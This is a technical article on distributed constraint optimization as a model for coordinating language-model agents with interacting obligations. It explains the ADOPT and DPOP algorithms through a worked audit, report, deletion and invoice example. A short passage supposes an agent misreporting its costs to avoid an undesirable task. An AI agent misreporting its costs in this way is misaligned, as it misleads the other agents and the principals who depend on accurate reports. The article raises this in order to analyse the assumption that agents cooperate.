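# Distributed constraint optimization as a model for AI agents with interacting obligations

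## How obligations become a distributed constraint problem

A distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP) is a mathematical model of several agents making choices, where rules forbid some combinations of choices and the remaining combinations differ in cost. In this literature, an agent is a program that controls one or more of the choices and sees only part of the problem. The agents exchange messages to try to find the allowed combination with the lowest total cost, or to show that the rules forbid every combination. *Distributed Problem Solving* (Yeoh and Yokoo, 2012) lists uses that include scheduling meetings, pointing sensors at targets and managing power distribution networks.

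The same kind of problem arises when people delegate work to language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions and write messages. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organization that can waive or change its obligations. An agent may have obligations that the other agents cannot see, and meeting them may limit what the others can do.

### Four agents and five valid plans

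Suppose a firm holds a batch of customer records, and four agents, each with a different principal, must each pick a day from 1 to 4 for one job. One agent audits the records on day y, another files a report on day z, a third deletes the records on day x, and a fourth sends the invoice on day w. The audit must come before the report (y < z), because the report describes what the audit found. The report must come before the deletion (z < x), so that the reporting agent can still check the figures against the records. The audit must also come before the deletion (y < x). The invoice can't go out before the day of the deletion (w ≥ x).

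Those four rules are hard constraints, so every acceptable plan must meet them, and breaking one has infinite cost. Three soft constraints assign finite costs to choices. Auditing on day 1 costs 3, secure storage costs 1 for each day between audit and deletion (x − y in total), and invoicing on day 4 costs 4.

A joint plan assigns one value to every variable of every agent. With four jobs and four possible days for each, there are 4⁴ = 256 joint plans. Only five are valid, meaning they break no hard constraint.

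| Audit y | Report z | Deletion x | Invoice w | Early audit | Storage | Late invoice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The difficulty lies in choosing between the top two rows, whose total costs differ only slightly. If the audit agent considered only its own costs, it would avoid day 1 and reduce them by 3. That would push the report to day 3 and the deletion to day 4, and the invoice agent would then incur a cost of 4. The two agents have no rule in common, and neither has any reason to know the other's costs. The lowest-cost joint plan therefore requires the audit agent to accept a higher cost to benefit an agent it may not know exists.

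Now suppose a regulator adds a rule that the firm must delete the records by day 2 (x ≤ 2). The earliest possible audit is on day 1, so the earliest report is on day 2 and the earliest deletion on day 3. The problem is now infeasible, meaning it has no valid joint plan. Yet each agent finds no conflict when it checks only its own rules. For instance, the deletion agent could satisfy every rule it knows with y = 1, z = 1 and x = 2, because the rule that separates the audit from the report belongs to the other two agents.

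### The formal definition

*Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2018) defines a DCOP as a tuple ⟨A, X, D, F, α⟩. A is a finite set of agents, X is a finite set of variables, and D gives each variable a finite domain of possible values. The ownership map α assigns each variable to the one agent that controls it, and every agent controls at least one variable. F is a set of cost functions. Each takes the values of some of the variables, called its scope, and returns either a non-negative number or a special value meaning "not allowed". Adding anything to this special value leaves it unchanged, so it behaves like infinity and can be written as ∞.

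The cost of a joint plan σ is the sum over all the cost functions, each applied to the part of σ in its scope:

F(σ) = f₁(σ) + f₂(σ) + … + fₖ(σ)

and the goal is a σ that makes this sum as small as possible. In the example there are seven cost functions, four hard and three soft. The rule that the report precedes the deletion becomes f(z, x) = 0 if z < x, and ∞ otherwise. The price of a late invoice becomes g(w) = 4 if w = 4, and 0 otherwise. One forbidden pair is enough to make the whole sum infinite, however cheap the rest of the plan.

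Without the soft constraints, every joint plan costs either 0 or ∞. The five valid plans tie, so finding a lowest-cost plan is the same as finding a valid one. This special case is the distributed constraint satisfaction problem (DisCSP). Yeoh and Yokoo illustrate how a DisCSP becomes a DCOP with wireless access points that must each pick a radio channel. In the DisCSP, two neighbors on the same channel violate a constraint, and any plan without such a clash is a solution. In the DCOP, a clash has infinite cost, and the other pairs of channels have different finite costs because outside interference makes some channels worse than others.

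The special case, the DisCSP, came first. Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues (1992) presented it in *Distributed Constraint Satisfaction for Formalizing Distributed Problem Solving*, together with asynchronous backtracking, a search in which the agents act at the same time instead of taking turns. Optimization followed in the next decade. In *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, Modi, Shen and colleagues (2003) objected that a DisCSP cannot represent degrees of quality, and introduced ADOPT, a search algorithm proved to find the best joint plan. Petcu and Faltings (2005) presented DPOP, which solves the problem in one pass up and down a tree, in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*.

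### The constraint graph, the pseudotree and completeness

Both algorithms exploit the fact that most agents do not constrain each other directly. A constraint graph shows this with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a constraint. In the example, x, y and z form a triangle, and w is connected only to x.

A pseudotree arranges the same graph as a rooted tree in which constraints run only between ancestors and descendants. With x at the root, one branch holds z with y below it, and the other holds only w. The constraint between y and x skips over z, and such an edge is called a backedge. No constraint connects w to y or z, so once x has a value the two branches are separate problems. If the deletion falls on day 3, the invoice agent can settle on day 3 without waiting for any other agent. The single chain y, z, x, w is also a valid pseudotree, but it makes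 this independence harder to see. Every connected constraint graph has at least one pseudotree, and Modi and colleagues assume that the agents build one before they start to search.

How much a pseudotree helps depends on its induced width. This is the largest number of ancestors with which any node and its descendants, taken together, share constraints. Here it is 2, because the audit day depends on both the report day and the deletion day. If all four variables constrained one another, it would be 3, and the pseudotree would have no separate branches.

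An algorithm is complete if it always finds the best joint plan or establishes that no valid one exists. In the satisfaction case, any valid plan counts as best. Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues (1998) proved in *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* that asynchronous backtracking is complete and always finishes in finite time, either with a valid plan or with a report that none exists. When the joint plan consists of obligations, establishing that no valid plan exists matters as much as finding one, because agents that have only failed to find a plan do not know whether to keep looking or to tell their principals that the duties conflict.

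Finding the best plan is NP-hard, and the known complete algorithms can need time or memory that grows exponentially with the size or density of the problem. If twenty agents each choose among four days, they have about a trillion joint plans. They can avoid most of the work when the problem is well structured, but no general method prevents exponential growth in the worst case.

### Which obligations fit

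The simplest obligations are deadlines, such as "file the report by day 3", which restrict one variable each. An ordering, or an exclusion such as two jobs that cannot use the same machine on the same day, becomes a table over two variables with ∞ in the forbidden cells. Rules like these over many agents can sometimes be split into pairs. *Agentic LLMs and Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (Picard, Yeoh and Zivan, 2026) gives the example of "all different", which is equivalent to "not equal" for each pair. A shared budget generally cannot be split this way. If three agents each want to spend 4 from a budget of 10, any two of them stay within it but all three together exceed it, so the constraint has to cover all three.

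Problems with shared capacity were among the earliest applications. *Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Satisfaction* (Yokoo and Hirayama, 2000) describes a communication network whose regions belong to different agents. Each agent chooses its part of a route, and link capacity limits which parts can be combined. The paper also reports that another team used DisCSP techniques to solve a hospital timetabling problem with ten departments of twenty nurses each. The departments were largely independent, except for transfers of nurses between them.

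Budgets for language-model agents can be written as similar constraints. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) express an agent's limits as a set of inequalities: its consumption of each resource (tokens, calls to outside services, money) must stay at or below a budget, and its running time must stay at or below a set duration. An agent also may not delegate more to others than it received. These are hard constraints, but an agent choosing a task learns how many tokens it took only afterwards, so the cost function has no definite value at the moment of choice. Nor does writing a budget into a prompt make it a hard constraint in the sense used in distributed constraint optimization. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often overran a tight token budget given in their instructions, and their own framework relies on a monitor that ends the contract when a budget runs out.

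In *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, a 2021 study of business processes, a legal obligation consists of a requirement, a trigger that brings it into force and a deadline. An achievement obligation requires the condition to hold at least once while the obligation is in force. A maintenance obligation requires it to hold the whole time, and *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) notes that such obligations are often prohibitions in practice. Achievement obligations translate well into a constraint problem, with the day as the variable and the deadline as the limit of its domain. Maintenance obligations also translate, but they can require many more variables. If an agent could break an obligation by a separate choice on each of thirty days, the problem needs thirty variables or some cruder summary of them.

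The model starts to fit poorly when obligations have triggers. If the trigger is another agent's choice, a table can still represent it. For example, "an audit on day 1 makes the report due by day 2" forbids y = 1 with z = 3 or 4. But the classical model cannot represent an outside event that may never happen, such as a court order. The agents must solve one problem now and a different one if the order arrives. Vague duties, such as "keep records no longer than necessary", cannot be written as tables until someone picks a number, and that decision belongs to the principal. Open-ended duties, such as keeping a client informed, lack a finite list of options.

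A deeper objection comes from legal logic. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that obligations differ from ordinary constraints because they can have exceptions, and because people can violate them without contradiction and sometimes make up for the violation. His target is temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, but the argument bears on any constraint model. He imagines a privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses a collector who destroys the information before anyone reads it. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. A company with no court order collects both kinds and destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the first violation but does not make the company permitted to collect personal information,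 so collecting the medical information is still a breach.

Cost tables can reproduce these verdicts. Collecting personal data without an order costs a finite amount if the company destroys the data and ∞ if it doesn't, while collecting medical data without an order costs ∞ either way. But the tables don't determine the finite amount. Governatori calls the compensated case legal but less ideal, and someone has to decide how much less ideal, in the same units as storage fees and late invoices. Infinite costs make all the breaches they apply to equally bad, so when every plan breaks some hard constraint, as with x ≤ 2 in the example, all 256 plans total ∞ and the sums can't be used to choose among them.

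### What the classical model takes for granted

The guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to meet in practice. The first, as Fioretto and colleagues describe it, is that each agent knows exactly the cost functions that involve its own variables, and only the agents involved know them. This rule protects privacy, but it also assumes that what each agent knows is accurate. Picard and colleagues observe that the field has long assumed that agents represent their principals' intentions correctly, and that this is often unrealistic. If the deletion agent has misread its contract, a complete algorithm will return a provably optimal plan for the wrong problem.

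The agents are also expected to cooperate by following the algorithm and reporting their true costs, even when the outcome is bad for them. In the example, the audit agent could avoid a day 1 audit by claiming that an early audit costs 5 instead of 3. The best plan would then appear to cost 7, so the runner-up at 6 would be chosen, raising the true total from 5 to 6. *M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) called the reliance on cooperative agents a major limitation of the algorithms of the time.

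The model assumes that messages may be delayed but always arrive, and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent. Yokoo and colleagues made this assumption, and later work mostly kept it. Picard and colleagues report that popular algorithms could behave significantly differently in more recent studies that allowed for delays and lost messages. The model also assumes that variables, rules and costs do not change while the agents are solving the problem. A regulator who adds x ≤ 2 halfway through breaks this assumption. Researchers have relaxed it in dynamic and probabilistic versions of the DCOP, each with its own algorithms and weaker or different guarantees. For convenience, many papers also assume one variable per agent and constraints only between pairs of variables, but Yokoo and colleagues considered these assumptions fairly simple to drop.

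Language-model agents raise a further problem for the listed assumptions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies three properties that older coordination theory did not account for: the agents do not always respond in the same way to the same input, they write to each other in ordinary language, and the meaning of their messages can drift over several rounds with no obvious error at any single step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about older mechanisms that depend on structured messages. The classical assumption covers only message delivery, so meaning can change even when every message arrives promptly and in order. For example, "after the report" could become "around the time of the report" by the third retelling.

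### Why not put one agent in charge

Yokoo and colleagues granted in 1998 that one agent could solve the whole problem with ordinary methods if all the knowledge could be gathered in one place. They gave three reasons why that might not be possible or desirable: communication overhead, the work of translating each agent's internal rules into a common format, and privacy. Yeoh and Yokoo add that agents can solve separate parts of a problem in parallel and that a central server is a single point of failure.

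Some of these reasons now matter less than others. With four agents and 256 plans, communication and speed don't matter, because one program could check every plan in well under a second. Translation may also be getting easier, if language models can reliably turn written duties into constraints. Privacy and authority remain stronger reasons. Yokoo and Hirayama had in mind agents that belong to different people or organizations. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language-model agents, between a single organization, where central control works well, and open networks of independently owned agents, where it does not. For example, an invoice agent's principal may have no right to see the audit schedule, and a competitor's coordinator may have no right to see the invoices or the schedule.

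A central solver also needs a boundary around the problem, and someone has to set it, even though it will generally separate obligations that constrain each other. Petcu and colleagues point out that although each person attends only a few meetings, it is generally impossible to find a set of meetings that has no constraints with any others. Similarly, contractors on one building site also work on other sites.

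Recent evidence, however, shows that distribution can worsen results in practice. *Worse Together* (2026) compared separate agents for several users with a single coordinator in four environments. The separate agents often did worse, though the size and even the direction of the gap varied with the model and setting. The causes included declining participation, unfinished work, and requests that never reached or influenced the agent concerned. A DCOP algorithm assumes that none of these problems occur. The results are a reason to centralize where the principals allow it, and they also show how agents can fail when no protocol requires them to respond.

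Coordination can be partly centralized. Some algorithms let one agent solve the problem for a small group, which is faster, but Fioretto and colleagues note that the other agents must then reveal their part of the problem to it. Picard and colleagues divide coordination by ownership in an example about researchers planning travel to a conference. Each researcher's flight and hotel agents coordinate centrally because they serve the same person, while the researchers' own agents negotiate shared cars and arrival times without a central coordinator. The amount of private information these algorithms reveal must be measured, since decentralization does not by itself protect privacy.

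### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Proofs about the algorithms are the strongest but narrowest evidence. A completeness proof covers every problem of the stated form, including untested ones, but only if the agents carry out each step as written, and no proof can show that a particular language model will do so.

Simulations measure what the proofs leave open, mainly how much computation and how many messages a typical problem takes and how much information the agents disclose. Yokoo and colleagues counted cycles. In each cycle, every agent reads its incoming messages, computes and sends replies, which can be read in the next cycle. Counting cycles makes algorithms comparable regardless of hardware, but it leaves out how long a cycle lasts, which matters a good deal if each one involves a call to a large model. The simulations also don't test whether agents would choose to follow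 the algorithm, because the experimenter programmed them to follow it.

In controlled experiments with language-model agents, the researcher knows the best plan in advance and can count how often the agents reach it, or how often they agree on a plan that breaks a rule. The results are specific to the models and prompts tested, and models change quickly enough that a failure rate from 2024 is weak evidence about an agent in use today. Audits of agents with their own goals directly test the assumption that agents cooperate, by giving an agent a reason to misreport or defect and observing what it does. These audits can show that a behavior occurs, but they are poor evidence of how common it is because the auditor created the incentive.

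Reports from systems in use involve real principals and real stakes, but usually nobody knows what the best joint plan would have been. Ye and Tan open with such a case, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a bill of $47,000. The case shows that this failure can happen and how much it can cost, but not how often it happens, because companies whose agents coordinated without trouble had no such bill to report.

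## ADOPT, a search algorithm proved to find the best joint plan

ADOPT (Asynchronous Distributed Optimization) is a complete algorithm in which agents work in parallel and exchange messages only with their neighbors in the constraint graph. Modi's doctoral dissertation, *Distributed Constraint Optimization for Multiagent Systems* (2003), describes it more fully than the original paper by Modi and colleagues. The journal version is *ADOPT* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2005).

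### Leaving a choice before it is proved bad

Any search for the lowest-cost plan needs a rule for when to abandon a partial plan. Synchronous branch and bound, the complete algorithm that ADOPT competed with, puts the agents in a single line and drops a partial plan only when it already costs more than the best full plan found so far. This rule never discards the best plan, but it requires one agent to add up costs from the whole problem before a partial plan can be dropped, so the agents take turns and most of them sit idle. Asynchronous backtracking avoids the wait only because it handles only hard constraints, where one broken constraint is enough to rule out a plan.

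In ADOPT, an agent leaves its current value as soon as another value might have a lower cost, without waiting to be certain. It judges this by lower bounds, which are numbers that the true costs cannot fall below. An agent can compute a first bound from its own constraints and raise it as other agents report, so it can act without waiting for them. If a report is late, the bound is lower than it could have been, but it is still correct.

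The drawback is that agents sometimes leave the best value and have to return to it. Much of ADOPT is designed to make returning efficient.

### Messages and bounds

Once the pseudotree is built, all the agents choose values simultaneously, and each sends its choice in a VALUE message to every neighbor below it in the tree. Each agent keeps a record, called its context, of the values chosen by agents above it. For each value d it could take, the agent uses its context to compute a local cost δ(d), the total cost of its constraints with agents above it. The local cost can also include costs that depend only on the agent's own variable, such as the price of an early audit.

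Costs travel upward. Each agent sends its parent COST messages with a lower and an upper bound on the best total for its whole subtree, meaning itself and everything below it. The parent stores these as lb(d, c) and ub(d, c), where c is the child and d is the value the parent had at the time. Before any report arrives, they are 0 and ∞. The parent's own bounds for d are then

LB(d) = δ(d) + the sum of lb(d, c) over its children

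UB(d) = δ(d) + the sum of ub(d, c) over its children

An agent's overall bounds, LB and UB, are the smallest LB(d) and the smallest UB(d), and the agent sends both to its parent in its next COST message. An agent with no children has no COST messages to wait for, so its two bounds are always equal.

The agents act at different times, so a COST message can be out of date when it arrives. Each message therefore includes the context in which the sender computed its bounds, and the receiver ignores the bounds if that context conflicts with its own. When a higher agent changes its value, the agents below it delete the stored bounds that depended on the old value. This keeps memory use small, but the agents must recompute the same costs if the old value comes back.

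Its parent, however, still has the total. That is the purpose of the third kind of message, THRESHOLD, which gives a child an allowance called the backtrack threshold. The child keeps its current value d while LB(d) is within the threshold. Once LB(d) exceeds it, the child switches to the value with the smallest lower bound. Every threshold starts at 0, and the agents maintain three conditions, which Modi calls invariants:

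LB ≤ threshold ≤ UB

threshold = δ(d) + the sum of t(d, c) over the children, for the current value d

lb(d, c) ≤ t(d, c) ≤ ub(d, c)

Here t(d, c) is the part of the allowance that the agent passes to child c. The first condition makes an agent raise its threshold when it learns that every plan has a higher cost, and lower it when it finds a plan with a lower cost. The other two conditions govern how it divides the allowance among its children.

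The division is initially a guess, because an agent that has deleted its bounds has no record of which child had the higher cost. Modi works through a case where an agent has a local cost of 1 and its two children once reported lower bounds of 4 and 6, for a total of 11. After a value above the agent changes and then changes back, its parent gives it a threshold of 11. The agent gives 10 to the first child and 0 to the second. The second child soon finds that its cost can't be lower than 6 and reports this, so the agent raises that child's share to 6 and cuts the other's to 4. Such reports correct wrong guesses, though this takes some time.

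### The four agents at work

In the records example, the deletion agent (x) is the root of a tree with two branches. One branch has the report agent (z) with the audit agent (y) below it, and the other has the invoice agent (w). The audit agent also receives VALUE messages directly from the root, but it sends costs only to the report agent.

The table follows the root through one possible run. Each cell gives the root's lower and upper bound for a deletion day.

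| Progress of the search | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Root's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0 |
| Day 1 tried | ∞, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0 |
| Day 2 tried | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0 |
| Day 3 tried | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ | 5, 5 | 0, ∞ | 0 |
| Day 4, only the invoice agent has reported | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ | 5, 5 | 4, ∞ | 4 |
| Day 4, both children have reported | ∞, ∞ | ∞, ∞ | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 5 |

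The root first tries day 1. No report can come before day 1, so the report agent's local cost is infinite for every value, and it sends ∞ back to the root. The root then tries day 2. Now the report could go out on day 1, but the audit agent finds no day before that and sends ∞ to the report agent, which passes it up to the root.

With the root on day 3, the report agent first tries day 1 for the report, but the audit agent returns a cost of ∞. The report agent then tries day 2, which forces the audit onto day 1, at a cost of 3 for the early audit and 2 for storage. The invoice agent can invoice on day 3 at no cost. The root now has an exact cost of 5 for day 3. This is the best plan, but the root still leaves day 3 because its lower bound for day 4 is still 0, which means day 4 might have a lower cost.

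The invoice agent answers first for day 4, because it depends only on the root. Invoicing on day 4 costs 4, which is below 5, so the root stays with day 4. Meanwhile, the report agent checks its options. A report on day 1 is impossible, one on day 2 leads to a cost of 6, and one on day 3 leads to a cost of 2 (audit on day 2, two days of storage). The agent reports the lowest cost, 2, which raises the root's total for day 4 to 6.

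The root's smallest lower bound, smallest upper bound and threshold are now all 5. An agent can stop when its threshold equals UB, if it is the root or its parent has already stopped. The root switches back to day 3 and sends its children a TERMINATE message. By then the report agent has deleted what it had learned about day 3, but the root gives it a threshold of 5. If the report agent tries day 2 first, the audit agent again reports 5. That is within the threshold, so the report agent stops on day 2 without trying day 1 again. The audit agent settles on day 1 and the invoice agent on day 3. Earlier asynchronous searches typically needed a separate procedure, with extra messages, to detect that all the agents had finished.

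### What to do about infinity

The trace treats ∞ as an ordinary number. Modi and colleagues also allow infinite costs in their definition of the problem, but their pseudocode corrects a child's allowance by repeatedly adding a fixed increment until it reaches the child's lower bound. If that bound is infinite, the loop never ends. The dissertation defines costs as natural numbers, which excludes infinity.

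The usual workaround is to replace infinity with a large finite number. *BnB-ADOPT* (Yeoh, Felner and Koenig, 2010) allows infinite costs in its definitions, but its experiments on sensors and meetings set infinity to 1,000,000. Ordinary costs in those experiments run from 0 to 100. The number has to be larger than the cost of any valid plan. In the records example, the most expensive valid plan costs 10, so 11 is enough. If breaking a rule cost only 2, the agents could audit on day 2 and both report and delete on day 3 for a total of 3, which is less than the best valid plan costs.

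A finite stand-in also changes what happens when the problem is infeasible. If each broken rule cost 11 and the regulator demanded deletion by day 2, ADOPT would finish normally with a plan costing 15. No valid plan can cost more than 10, so a total of 15 means that none exists. But the agents have to check the total against that limit, or they will carry out a plan that breaks a hard constraint, believing it is optimal.

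### The three theorems

Write OPT for the lowest cost an agent's subtree can achieve, given the values chosen above it. The first theorem is that LB ≤ OPT ≤ UB always holds, for every agent. The proof works from the bottom of the tree upward. For an agent without children, all three are equal. For any other agent, OPT is the minimum over its values d of the local cost plus the children's own optimal costs given d. If each child's lower bound is no higher than that child's optimum, replacing the optima with the bounds can only make the sum smaller, so the agent's LB is no higher than its OPT. The upper bound works the same way in reverse. The proof needs each agent to report to one parent only, because otherwise someone higher up could count the same cost twice. (The restriction slows things down when an expensive constraint links the root to an agent far below. *ADOPT-ing*, a later extension,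 allows cost reports to go to any agent they concern.)

The second theorem is that if the values above an agent stop changing, its threshold will eventually equal its UB. The proof is also by induction from the bottom up. An agent without children has LB = UB, and the first invariant keeps the threshold between them, so it equals both. Any other agent changes its value only when the lower bound for that value rises, and by the first theorem lower bounds can't rise past the optimum, so the agent eventually settles on a value d. Its children then have fixed contexts too, and by the induction hypothesis each of them eventually reports an upper bound equal to its allowance, ub(d, c) = t(d, c). Adding the local cost to both sides gives UB(d) = threshold. UB is at most UB(d), and the threshold is at most UB, so all three are equal.

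In that argument, a number could rise forever and still stay below the ceiling if the rises kept shrinking. Whole-number costs prevent this, and Yeoh and colleagues state explicitly in the proof for their own algorithm that each rise is at least some fixed amount. The ceiling must also be finite, which is another reason to replace ∞ with a number.

The third theorem is that every agent's final threshold equals its OPT. The proof works down from the root. The root gets no THRESHOLD messages, so its threshold starts at 0 and rises only when LB does. When the root finishes, its LB, threshold and UB are equal, and by the first theorem OPT lies between the bounds, so the threshold equals OPT. If a parent's final threshold were right but one child's were too high, another child's would be too low, because the parent divides a fixed sum among its children. That second child would find no plan within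 its threshold and would report a higher lower bound, so the parent would have to adjust the shares. The parent could not have finished yet, which contradicts the assumption that the thresholds were final.

The second theorem guarantees that the root stops, because it has no agents above it to change its context. Its children's contexts are then fixed, so they can stop too, and so on down the tree.

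### Time, memory and stopping early

In the worst case, ADOPT's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, but its memory grows only polynomially. With n variables, an agent stores a context of at most n values, plus a lower and an upper bound for each pairing of one of its values with one of its children. Storing a separate context with each report can take n² space. An agent can avoid this by keeping a single context, but then it must discard all its bounds whenever any value in that context changes.

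When an exact answer would take too long, the user can set an error bound b and accept any plan that costs at most b more than the best one. Only the root changes its behavior, setting its threshold to LB + b, or to UB if that is smaller, and it stops under the same condition as before. In the records example with b = 1, the root could stop as soon as the invoice agent reports a cost of 4 for day 4, without waiting for the report and audit agents, because its lower bound is then 4 and it already has a plan costing 5. That plan happens to be the best one. In an example from Modi, agents with b = 4 stop at a plan that costs 4, although another plan costs 0.

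This guarantee is useful because nobody has to know the optimal cost beforehand. Someone does have to decide how much extra cost, b, is acceptable, in the units the constraints use. With hard constraints, b must also stay well below the number that stands in for infinity. If b were 11 or more in the example, a plan that broke a rule could count as close enough to optimal.

### The graph-coloring simulations

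Modi and colleagues tested ADOPT on graph coloring. Each agent picks one of three colors for its node, and the cost is the number of edges that connect nodes of the same color. A link density of 2 means there are twice as many edges as nodes. Each result is the average number of cycles over 25 random graphs.

On graphs with link density 2, ADOPT needed about 100 times fewer cycles than synchronous branch and bound at 14 agents. To find out why, the team built a second algorithm, synchronous iterative deepening, which searches by lower bounds as ADOPT does but lets only one agent act at a time. ADOPT needed 7 times fewer cycles than this algorithm at 25 agents and 8 times fewer at 40. So parallel work accounts for part of the gain, and searching by lower bounds accounts for much of the rest.

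Denser graphs reduced both advantages. At link density 3, the gain over branch and bound was around 10-fold at 14 agents, and the gain from parallel work was only 2.4-fold at 25 agents. This is expected because more constraints leave fewer branches of the tree that agents can search independently. ADOPT would help less with a set of obligations where almost everyone's duties affect everyone else's than it did with these sparse graphs.

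Allowing some error made ADOPT much faster. With 18 agents, link density 3 and an error bound of 5, it finished in under 200 cycles, while finding the optimum took 35 times as many (the dissertation gives 30 times). The plans were also better than the bound guaranteed. With a bound of 3, they were optimal in 90 percent of cases and had one more violation than the optimum in the rest.

A cycle can take longer in ADOPT than in a sequential algorithm, because an ADOPT agent may process several messages per cycle instead of one. Modi examined this effect with a simple model of running time. When sending messages took about a thousand times as long as checking a constraint, ADOPT's savings in time were similar to its savings in cycles. When the two took equally long, ADOPT was no faster than synchronous iterative deepening. On a single processor, ADOPT and synchronous iterative deepening took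 about the same time, and both were much faster than branch and bound. ADOPT's advantage could therefore shrink for language-model agents, whose computation may take longer than their messages.

### BnB-ADOPT

ADOPT's main weakness was that agents left values early and kept returning to combinations they had already examined and deleted. BnB-ADOPT keeps the tree and similar messages but changes the rule for leaving a value. An agent stays with a value until that value's lower bound reaches either the cost of the best plan found so far for the current context or a threshold from its parent that cuts the search short. While the context stays the same, the agent doesn't return to a value it has left until it has finished comparing all of them.

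This restores the older requirement that an agent have proof before it gives up a choice, but the agents still work asynchronously. Each agent needs an upper bound only for its own subtree, so no agent has to add up costs for the whole problem. Letting agents give up choices without proof is therefore only one way to make the search asynchronous.

Yeoh and colleagues compared the two algorithms on graph coloring, sensor scheduling and meeting scheduling, with 50 random problems for each setting. BnB-ADOPT was up to ten times faster on large problems, both in cycles and in a measure that counts constraint checks and message delays. Its advantage grew with the number of agents and the range of costs. ADOPT could be faster on simple problems, such as those where every constraint cost was either 0 or 1. Both algorithms start from estimates of the remaining cost, and ADOPT makes better use of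 them when they are accurate. ADOPT's agents also repeated far more of the contexts they explored, which supports this explanation.

The same paper adds relative error bounds, such as "at most three times the lowest cost", which a user can set without having to estimate the lowest cost. In the graph-coloring tests, allowing a factor of 3 produced plans that cost less than 1.3 times the minimum.

### What the proof assumes of every agent

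Some of the assumptions are fairly easy to relax. A constraint over three or more variables, such as a shared budget, works if all its agents lie on one path from the root and the lowest of them computes the cost. Lost messages can leave two agents waiting for each other forever, but Modi fixed this by having agents resend their values and costs after a period of silence. Only TERMINATE messages need confirmation. In tests where a fifth of messages were lost, runs took 19 to 29 percent longer, depending on the number of agents, and every run still ended with an optimal plan.

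The rule against negative costs is harder to relax. If a cost reported later could lower the total, the sum of the costs seen so far would no longer be a lower bound on it. A reward for meeting an obligation therefore has to be expressed as a cost for missing it.

The proof's strictest assumption is that every agent executes the protocol exactly. Each agent must add the bounds correctly, attach the right context, delete what has become invalid and pass on allowances that sum to its threshold. If an agent does this only most of the time, the proof no longer guarantees the best plan. Suppose the report agent makes one arithmetic error and reports 7 instead of 5 for deletion on day 3. The root then has 7 for day 3 and 6 for day 4, so it picks day 4 and stops, and the firm pays 6 instead of 5. Every later step is correct, and no message looks wrong to the agent that receives it.

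After the search, each agent can easily check the final plan against its own hard constraints and catch any that are broken. A plan that satisfies them all but isn't the best one would pass these checks, and someone would have to repeat the search to find out that a better plan existed.

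## DPOP, which solves the problem in one pass up and down a tree

ADOPT saves memory by deleting costs and recalculating them when it needs them. DPOP (Distributed Pseudotree Optimization Procedure) is also complete, but it uses a distributed form of dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. Each agent works out how the lowest cost for its part of the tree depends on the choices above it, then sends its parent the full result as a table.

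### Costs go up, choices come down

In the first phase, the agents build the pseudotree. They elect a root, which passes a token to one of its neighbors in the constraint graph. An agent with the token passes it to a neighbor that hasn't had it yet or, if there is none, back to the agent that first gave it the token. No constraint can connect two branches, because an agent gives the token back only once all its neighbors have had it.

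The choice of root and the order of visits affect the induced width, and finding the order that gives the lowest width is NP-hard. Petcu (2007), in *A Class of Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, describes a rule of thumb that starts with the agent that has the most neighbors and always passes the token to the best-connected neighbor. In the records example, this makes the deletion agent (x) the root. The report and audit agents tie for the next place. If the report agent (z) gets the token first, the audit agent (y) goes below it and the invoice agent (w) forms the other branch, as in the ADOPT example.

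In the second phase, tables travel up from the bottom of the tree. Petcu and Faltings maximize utility, which explains the name UTIL for these messages, but the method works the same way with costs. An agent's separator is the set of higher agents that share a constraint with it or with any agent below it. For every combination s of the separator's values, the agent computes

table(s) = the minimum, over its own values v, of [its local cost for v and s + the sum of its children's tables for v and s]

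It sends the result to its parent and remembers which v gave each minimum.

The audit agent has no children, so it starts immediately. Its separator contains the report day and the deletion day, so its table has 4 × 4 = 16 entries.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| z = 2 | ∞ | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| z = 3 | ∞ | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| z = 4 | ∞ | 4 | 1 | 1 |

For example, with the report on day 3 and deletion on day 4, the audit could fall on day 1 at a cost of 6 or on day 2 at a cost of 2, so the entry is 2. Some entries describe impossible plans, such as a report on day 4 after a deletion on day 2. The audit agent can't exclude them, because the rule z < x belongs to the other two agents.

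The report agent adds that rule, which leaves only three finite entries: 5 for z = 2 and x = 3, 6 for z = 2 and x = 4, and 2 for z = 3 and x = 4. It takes the lowest entry in each column and sends the root (∞, ∞, 5, 2), one number for each deletion day. The invoice agent sends (0, 0, 0, 4). The root adds the two lists to get (∞, ∞, 5, 6) and chooses day 3.

In the third phase, agents send their choices down the tree in VALUE messages. The report agent learns that deletion is on day 3, looks up its best reply and picks day 2. The audit agent looks up its best day for z = 2 and x = 3, which is day 1, and the invoice agent picks day 3. The total is 5, the same optimum that ADOPT found, but no agent had to return to a value it had left. DPOP can also handle infinite costs, unlike ADOPT's pseudocode, because its agents only add and compare numbers.

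### How a dimension appears and disappears
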